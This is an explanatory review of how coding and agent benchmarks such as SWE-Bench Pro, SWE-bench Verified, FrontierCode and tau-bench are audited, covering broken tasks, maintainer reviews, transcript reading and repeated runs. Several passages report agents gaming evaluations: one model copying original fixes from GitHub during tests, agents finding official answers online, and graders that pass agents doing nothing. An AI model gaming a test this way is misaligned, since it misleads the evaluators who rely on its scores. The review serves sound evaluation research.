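Some issues contain the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* cites Aleithan and colleagues, who found that this was true for 32.67% of the successful patches they screened on SWE-bench. Brand and Denain don't consider this a flaw, because people who report faults in open-source software often suggest a fix. But a suggested fix does make the tasks easier than work that starts from a vague complaint.

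### SWE-Bench Pro and the audit of July 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. Each task adds a list of requirements to the problem description, so agents know more of what the hidden tests expect. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination when it probed models on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

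*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the next day on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with the help of Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required feature. In one task, from a project called flipt, the tests instead reject a correct solution. The project's programmers had mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the tests require that behaviour.

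OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

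The engineers judged each task before they looked at the automated analysis. But every task they saw had already been flagged, and OpenAI does not describe mixing in any sound tasks to measure how often they would wrongly call one broken. The estimate could also be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed.

### How a model can pass a broken task

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means about 587 passes and 144 failures. If 200 of the tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least 56 of them, even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105.

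Weak tests explain some of these passes, because "broken" includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete solutions. The agent-assisted review found about 30 such tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers found about 69 (9.4%). Even if the model passed all of them, at least 26 of its other passes by the review's count, or 36 by the engineers', were on tasks with a different fault, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions.

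A strict test rejects some correct solutions, but not necessarily all. An agent may choose the expected name or wording by luck, because the rest of the project's code follows the same convention, or because it memorised the original fix in training. Some of the tasks may also not be broken.

Agents can also look up the answer during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the original solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When access to GitHub was blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' stored history. Evaluators can prevent this kind of copying more easily than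 contamination, because they can cut off the network and delete the history but can't remove what a model learned in training.

To find out how much each explanation contributes, researchers would need to compare a model's result on each task with the reviewers' verdict on that task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings from both audits without labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't check the 59.4% and 30% figures task by task. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with audit results, the hidden requirements, the checks for leaked solutions and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

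### Commercial motives and other audits

Some critics suspected OpenAI of acting out of self-interest. A Chinese news article, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), reports complaints that the company rejected SWE-Bench Pro just after Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 on it. The timing does look convenient, but the audit had probably begun well before, since it involved five reviews of each of 286 tasks, or 1,430 in total. OpenAI could still choose when to publish it. However, the company's motive doesn't affect whether the tasks are broken, and people outside OpenAI had found the same kinds of fault months earlier.

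Datacurve, the company behind one of those earlier audits, had a commercial motive of its own. In May 2026, it reported that SWE-Bench Pro's tests had passed about 8% of wrong solutions and failed about 25% of correct ones, and used these figures to introduce its benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge whether each patch really solved the problem. For DeepSWE, it found corresponding error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%.

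That makes 900 runs on each benchmark, but they give a less precise estimate than 900 independent results would, because a test that requires a name the task doesn't state will reject correct solutions run after run. In the extreme case where each task's tests reject either all correct solutions or none, the 25% has a standard error of about 8 points, as it would with only 30 results, and a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 40%. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, though Datacurve counted rejected solutions and OpenAI counted broken tasks.

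*TestJack* (2026) has since audited DeepSWE too, and found that 29 of its 113 tasks have instructions that leave out at least one requirement. But unclear instructions do not always lead to an unfair grade. In one task that *TestJack* examines in detail, the instructions can be read in two ways, and the official tests give the same result for both.

Scale AI itself carried out the most thorough check of SWE-Bench Pro, together with Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the tasks that automated audits had flagged, and then reviewed the whole set. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

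| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or its set-up | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but about half of them had problems only with the grading software or its set-up. The first four rows of the table total 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two teams used different categories and may not have picked the same tasks. The similar figures also help to answer the charge of self-interest, because Scale AI had little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35% of the same 731 tasks as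 too strict, but the pair could not measure false alarms on SWE-Bench Pro because they had no tasks from it that were known to be sound.

Dan and colleagues repaired strict tasks by adding the missing requirement to the instructions and leaving the tests unchanged, the opposite of Aggarwal and Hu's approach. In a task from the security scanner vuls, the test passes only if an application's name appears as "Sample", but agents that followed the original instructions reported "Sample.app". The team added the requirement to remove the ending. For each repair of this kind, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a fix from the new instructions, and the team kept the repair only if that fix passed.

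The 11 systems tested scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5, failed only four. Most of the failures that had seemed to show the limits of leading models disappeared once the tasks were repaired. Some of the improvement comes from giving agents more information than before, and memorisation may still help, since the projects and their fixes are older than the models.

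Dan and colleagues had an AI agent read the instructions, tests and gold patches without running anything, and a person checked its work. This flagged 161 tasks. The team found another 39 by running four agent set-ups on every task and examining their failures. Some strict tests are hard to spot by reading because a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that the tests would reject, while a capable agent may write one when it attempts the task.

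## SWE-bench: asking maintainers whether they would accept the code

Tests check what code does when it runs. A project's maintainers also have to read the code, fit it into the existing codebase and keep it working for years, so they reject some changes that work. Researchers can use these decisions as an outside standard for judging a coding benchmark's scores. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for SWE-bench Verified in March 2026.

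### Four maintainers and five models

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full set.

Epoch AI had already run five models on the issues: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the resulting patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that had failed the tests, and used the 31 failed patches to check this.

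The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This made the review more lenient than a real one.

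Each maintainer saw the same issue several times, with patches from different models, and could have grown stricter or more lenient. METR found no sign of this. The chance of acceptance changed by 1.6 percentage points from one round to the next, with a standard error of 3.7.

### Human patches as a baseline

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average they thought these patches were about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the refusals were probably over matters of taste.

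If maintainers turn down a third of the code that their own projects once merged, it would be unfair to expect AI patches to reach 100%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

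After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 57% of the issues and that maintainers accepted about 22.5%, or 33% after the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged a little over 40% of the patches that passed the tests. METR rounds this up to "roughly half" in its summary.

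The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error is 6.8 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be large at either end of that interval, at about 17 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 with 81%. The baseline could also be too high, because maintainers who remembered that their project had merged a patch might have been more willing to accept it. That would make the models look worse than they were.

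### Why maintainers turned down patches that had passed

METR sorted the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches into three main groups. Some patches did not resolve the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

Patches in the first two groups are false acceptances in the strict sense, because tests are supposed to catch code that doesn't work. The SWE-ABS project's stricter tests had exposed many of these too. Weak tests are hard to spot even for people looking for them, and OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro differed more on this fault than on any other.

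Better unit tests wouldn't catch poor code quality, because the code already behaves correctly. In Messick's terms, SWE-bench is too narrow to measure whether a model can do a maintainer's work, although it may still be a reasonable measure of whether a model can make code behave as specified.

The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many had gone from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

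METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model succeeds at half of the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
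| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These times are rough because SWE-bench gives only a range for each task, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR used the geometric mean of each range, which is 30 minutes in this example. Few of the tasks are very short or very long, so some of the horizons are extrapolations. METR trusts the finding that horizons are much longer when code is graded by tests than when it is reviewed by maintainers, but not the exact figures.

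### Whether acceptance rose more slowly

The adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year. If this difference is real, the benchmark overstates progress as well as current ability. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference also depends on which patches METR includes.

| Patches included | Gap in points (standard error) | How much more slowly acceptance rose, in points a year (standard error) |
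|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5, which did not set a record | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row. The difference in speed, which METR calls weak evidence, nearly disappears when GPT-5 is excluded and changes sign for scikit-learn.

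A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, fitted several curves to METR's acceptance rates, found that a flat line matched them slightly better than a gentle rise, and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. METR tested too few models to settle whether that is true. One reader replied that the choice of models was partly responsible for the result, since METR had tested a mixture of Sonnet models, an Opus model and GPT-5 instead of each company's best model in turn. METR's figures imply that adjusted acceptance rose by about 18 points a year over the whole period.

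### What the agents had to do without

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR counts a patch as rejected even if the maintainer only asks for it to follow the project's naming convention, which an agent could probably fix in a minute. Better instructions might have prevented some of these rejections.

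The review also lacked the continuous integration tools that projects normally use to test every proposed change and check its style automatically. METR could not keep these tools working on old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them to review the patches without the tools. The issues were old, and the maintainers may apply different standards now. The study covers one harness and part of one benchmark, and its latest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so its percentages are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

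### One wrongly rejected patch in 27 issues

METR checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, and its results seem to contradict OpenAI's audit. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them (3.7%), whereas OpenAI had found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited.

The two figures measure different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR asked whether a particular patch that had failed was good enough to accept. A test that requires the function name `get_annotation` is unfair, but a patch that fails it may also be wrong for other reasons. If a patch works but is badly written, an engineer who looks only at behaviour could count its failure as a wrongful rejection, while a maintainer would still refuse it.

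The samples also differ. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, and faulty tasks can explain a larger share of a stronger model's failures. Suppose 80 of the 500 tasks cannot be passed fairly. A model that solves half the benchmark fails 250 tasks, so the faulty ones can explain at most 32% of its failures. For a model that solves 80% of the benchmark and fails only 100 tasks, they can explain up to 80%. METR's models were mostly nearer the first case, so a larger share of their failures was probably genuine.

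METR's figure of 3.7% is also very uncertain. It rests on one case in 27, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 19%, and the patches were not a random sample, because they came from a pilot and a later check. If maintainers would have accepted 3.7% of all the patches that failed the tests, the adjusted gap would shrink only from 24 points to about 22, but at 19% it would shrink to about 12.

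### Acceptance in real projects

Agents now submit many pull requests to real projects, and maintainers often accept them. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the agent pull requests it studied, which reorganised code without changing what it does. This rate isn't comparable with the unadjusted rate for test-passing patches in METR's study, which was just over half as high, because the tasks were different and people may have corrected or filtered an agent's work before the decision.

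Real merge decisions are an imperfect standard too. Many of the merged changes in that study introduced new pylint warnings. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes in which agents had tried to make software faster. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the software slower. For 28 of the fixes, the accompanying tests were also run on the old code. In 17 cases they passed, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

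Maintainers also leave some good changes unmerged. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) looked at 8,106 pull requests from five agents and found that failing tests and incomplete fixes were common among the unmerged ones, but that timing and workflow problems were common too. METR's maintainers, by contrast, judged every patch on its content.

### The 2025 review of 18 tasks

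METR had run a smaller comparison in 2025 for its *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

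Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one acceptable, about a third of the time the original work had taken. On that estimate the patches were still useful, although none was ready to merge.

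Zero acceptances out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 60%, so the 2025 review doesn't conflict with the 2026 study. The review also used a stricter standard. It counted missing tests as a fault, while maintainers in the 2026 study were told to ignore them, and that difference alone would account for all four refusals. The review's tasks were also larger, with human patches that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

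### Timing developers with and without AI

The two comparisons above judge code that an agent wrote alone. For a developer, what matters more may be how long the work takes with an AI tool at hand. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR in a randomised trial. Sixteen developers listed real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. They reported how long each one took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. The effect is

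S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers expected −24%. The result was +19%, which would turn a two-hour task into one of about two hours and 23 minutes. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20%. Their mistake is a warning against using surveys as the outside standard for a benchmark.

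The models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, which is partly why the slowdown surprised people. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes it a little less surprising. Time saved on a first draft may go into correcting it. But the maintainer study did not measure correction time, and the trial has limits too. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from +2% to +39%, the developers knew their projects unusually well, and fewer than half had previously used Cursor, the trial's main AI tool. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, recalled holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

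That problem got worse and made the follow-up unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimate was now −18% for ten developers from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new ones (interval −15% to +9%). These estimates suggest a modest saving, but both intervals include zero.

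Becker and colleagues consider even these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most, and METR thinks the true time saving was larger.

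*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, gives some support to this. It estimates that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall and 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. Their forecasts were thus somewhat informative, but the time saved was still modest on the tasks they did submit.

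One way around the refusals is to give everybody AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and given eight hours to speed up the same program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measures the advantage of one model over another, not of AI over no AI, and a program's running time doesn't show whether anyone would want to maintain the code.

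### Benchmarks built on maintainers' criteria

Hiring maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive, so some newer benchmarks have maintainers write down their standards in advance. The best known is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 projects. More than 20 open-source developers, working on projects they maintain, spent over 40 hours on each task.

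The developers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and less serious quality criteria. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Unit tests check behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Another model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so that correct patches aren't rejected for using different names. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code. This check would have exposed the 17 sets of useless tests in *Merged, Not Measured*.

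In one task, the agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this grounds for rejecting a patch, so the patch failed.

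When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Those figures imply about 87% on the easiest 50, so quoting a different subset can give readers a very different impression. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version.

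A score of 45.5% includes partial credit and has no human baseline like METR's 68%, so it does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. Such a baseline could be well below 100%, because in 80% of the new tasks the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged. Lu and colleagues also don't report checking the scores against maintainers' decisions on a sample of agents' patches.

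Cognition's commercial interest in the subject is a reason for care, though it isn't clear which way it would bias the results. The company gains if buyers see it as an authority on code quality, and it presents the low scores as evidence that existing agents fall short. Lu and colleagues describe an 81% advantage over other benchmarks in two ways, once as a lower rate of false acceptances than SWE-Bench Pro and once as fewer grading errors of both kinds. Outsiders can't check either version, because the tasks are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* republishes Cognition's scores without rerunning the tests, and notes that the models ran in different harnesses, including Devin. Cognition does not rely on benchmarks when it chooses models. Silas Alberti, who worked on FrontierCode, says in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* that "we trust no eval". Instead, the company has its best developers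 use each new model for a day and see whether they would keep the code.

Outsiders can check more of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026). Engineers wrote its 100 tasks, which also have blockers meant to capture what a maintainer would refuse. Nearly half of the tasks have control patches, all of which the grader must classify correctly. Some of these patches are correct but differ from the reference solution, and others are lazy or deliberately deceptive. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Pigott has released 24 of the tasks with their graders and results, and kept the other 76 private to limit contamination.

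## Agent benchmarks: reading transcripts, checking graders and repeating runs

Agent benchmarks other than SWE-bench have a model search live websites, reproduce a scientific paper's results or deal with customers. *τ-bench* (2024) covers customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent chats with a customer, played by another language model, and looks up or changes records in a database. At the end, the grader compares the database with the state it should be in.

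A test of an agent has at least five parts, while a question-and-answer test needs little more than a question and an answer key. A fault in any part of an agent test can change the score.

| Part | In an airline test | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The customer's request and the airline's rules | The instructions leave out something the grader requires |
| Environment | The booking database and the computer it runs on | A website changes, or the computer runs out of memory |
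| Harness | The software that gives the model its prompts, tools and limits | A tool is missing, or two instructions conflict |
| Grader | The comparison of the final database with the correct one | It passes an agent that did nothing |
| Report | The share of tasks passed | It omits the time limit or the number of runs |

### Checking the grader

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It separates two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader records a pass if, and only if, the agent has completed the task. A score is good evidence of ability when both links hold:

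ability ⇔ task completed ⇔ pass recorded

The checklist also covers reporting, such as whether a benchmark's makers give statistical uncertainty and compare agents with simple baselines. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

One simple baseline is an agent that does nothing. In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The right response is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that returns only empty messages passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, which is higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

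Zhu and colleagues call this an overestimate of 38%, but 38% is the most an agent could gain without doing any work. An agent that looks up the rules and correctly refuses the request also leaves the database unchanged, and it deserves to pass. Nobody can tell from the final database which of the two happened. The problem is much smaller in the shop part, where only 6% of the tasks are impossible.

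Other faults lower scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. In its browser section, 13 of the 46 tasks had stopped working because websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, that figure is right only if the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task.

Wang, Li and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) and found that most of the graders could give near-perfect scores to an agent that had not solved a single task. Repairs reduced the share of vulnerable tasks to under 10% on four of the benchmarks. A vulnerable grader does not prove that published scores are too high, because the agents may have solved the tasks anyway.

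Some benchmark makers now use the 2025 checklist themselves. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through its three parts and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. But careful review before release may not be enough. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, had been through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat it. Within months of its release, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks.

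Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the grader disagreed. One grader required a database file to stay identical down to the last byte, which the instructions didn't mention. Outside software or websites had changed in 43%, and 29% had problems such as too little memory. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

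They then ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores moved by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.958), and no agent moved more than three places. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the change on the repaired tasks. Agents had often solved these five correctly, but the old graders had rejected the solutions.

Language models helped to find the faults, but people had to check their work. Buchanan and colleagues report precision of 57.1% and recall of 71.4%, which implies that the models flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because its findings were used in deciding which tasks to repair.

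### Reading transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what an agent wrote and did during a test, and may be thousands of steps long. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected transcripts by running nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

There were too many transcripts for people to read in full, so the researchers used language models to search them for particular kinds of behaviour, such as breaking an instruction or taking a shortcut. The main search covered 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, and people checked a sample of the results.

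Some passes were not evidence of the ability being tested. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents found the benchmark's official answer online in eight cases. Some failures were also much worse than others. Agents sometimes paid for a flight with the wrong credit card. An agent that does this scores zero, and so does one that stops and admits it can't finish, but a customer would much prefer the second.

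Other transcripts suggested that scores were too low. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause all of those failures, because on two of the benchmarks even successful runs almost always included a failed tool call.

Instructions also caused problems. AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence. The benchmark also calls for a blank answer when an agent can't find the information, but the harness called for an answer and a separate marker. So some models explained why they were not answering, and the grader treated the explanation as their answer.

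The search also showed that a harness supplied with τ-bench included worked examples copied from the benchmark's own tasks. The scores alone would not have revealed this leak. Kapoor and colleagues discovered it only after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded the whole set of results.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from several organisations. METR found a scoring bug that had led it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on a set of software tasks. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, an overly strict grader had underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

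Transcripts can also show how an agent reached a correct result. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,815 transcripts from 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classified 10.7% of the passing runs as lucky, meaning that a weak process led to a correct patch. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. But the method compares each run with others that solved the same task, so it may undervalue a sound approach that few agents take.

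### Repeating runs

For work such as customer service, where consistency matters, *τ-bench* introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Kelly and colleagues calculate their strict score for easy questions this way. C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

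Two agents with the same average score can have very different values of pass^5.

| Agent | Average score | All five attempts succeed (pass^5) | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves every task with probability 0.8 | 80% | 0.8⁵ = 33% | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% |

Which agent is better depends on the work. A programmer who can test the result and try again would do better with the agent in the second row, which nearly always succeeds eventually. An airline might prefer the agent in the first row, because the airline could learn which requests to pass to a person.

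Real agents fall somewhere between the two. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two harnesses with two randomness settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% in one harness, with a pass^5 of 15.5%. Its pass^5 would have been 34.4% if it had always solved the same tasks, and about 0.5% if it had been equally likely to solve every task.

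Single-run scores on the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across the ten runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next word, did not remove the variation. For example, two such runs on a Django task produced the same first 93 tokens. In one, the model then looked in a single file and put its code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

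Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to detect a real difference between two agents. Their figures follow from a standard formula:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs, and d is the difference to be detected. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, or 9,000 task attempts in total. A one-point difference takes 36 runs of each. More runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

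Faulty tasks lower pass^k more than they lower the average. Suppose an agent fails a task only when the simulated customer gives it wrong information, which happens half the time. The agent then scores 50% on that task on average, but only 3% on pass^5. Kirgis and colleagues found such errors, along with ambiguous tasks, when they read transcripts from the airline part of τ-bench. They concluded that pass^5 had understated leading agents' abilities by nearly 50%.

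In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task with probability 0.8 scores 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure means little without the average success rate.

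Rabanser and colleagues combined this with other measures, such as how well an agent performs when instructions are reworded and whether it can predict when it is likely to fail. Across 15 models released over two years, accuracy rose considerably while the combined score improved only slightly. They weighted the components equally by default, but a user who cares mainly about consistent results might weight them differently.

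### Changing the harness and the computer

The runs by Bjarnason and colleagues show how much a comparison can depend on the harness. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% and Devstral-2 scored 34.9% in R2E-Gym, the harness that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. In a simpler harness that none of the models had been trained in, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% and Devstral-2 scored 63.5%. Testing only in R2E-Gym would have suggested that the two models were about equally good.

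Kapoor and colleagues found another such interaction on a web-browsing benchmark, where Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's models in another. Harnesses made for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, as they did in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Higher reasoning settings helped less reliably, leaving accuracy unchanged or lowering it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

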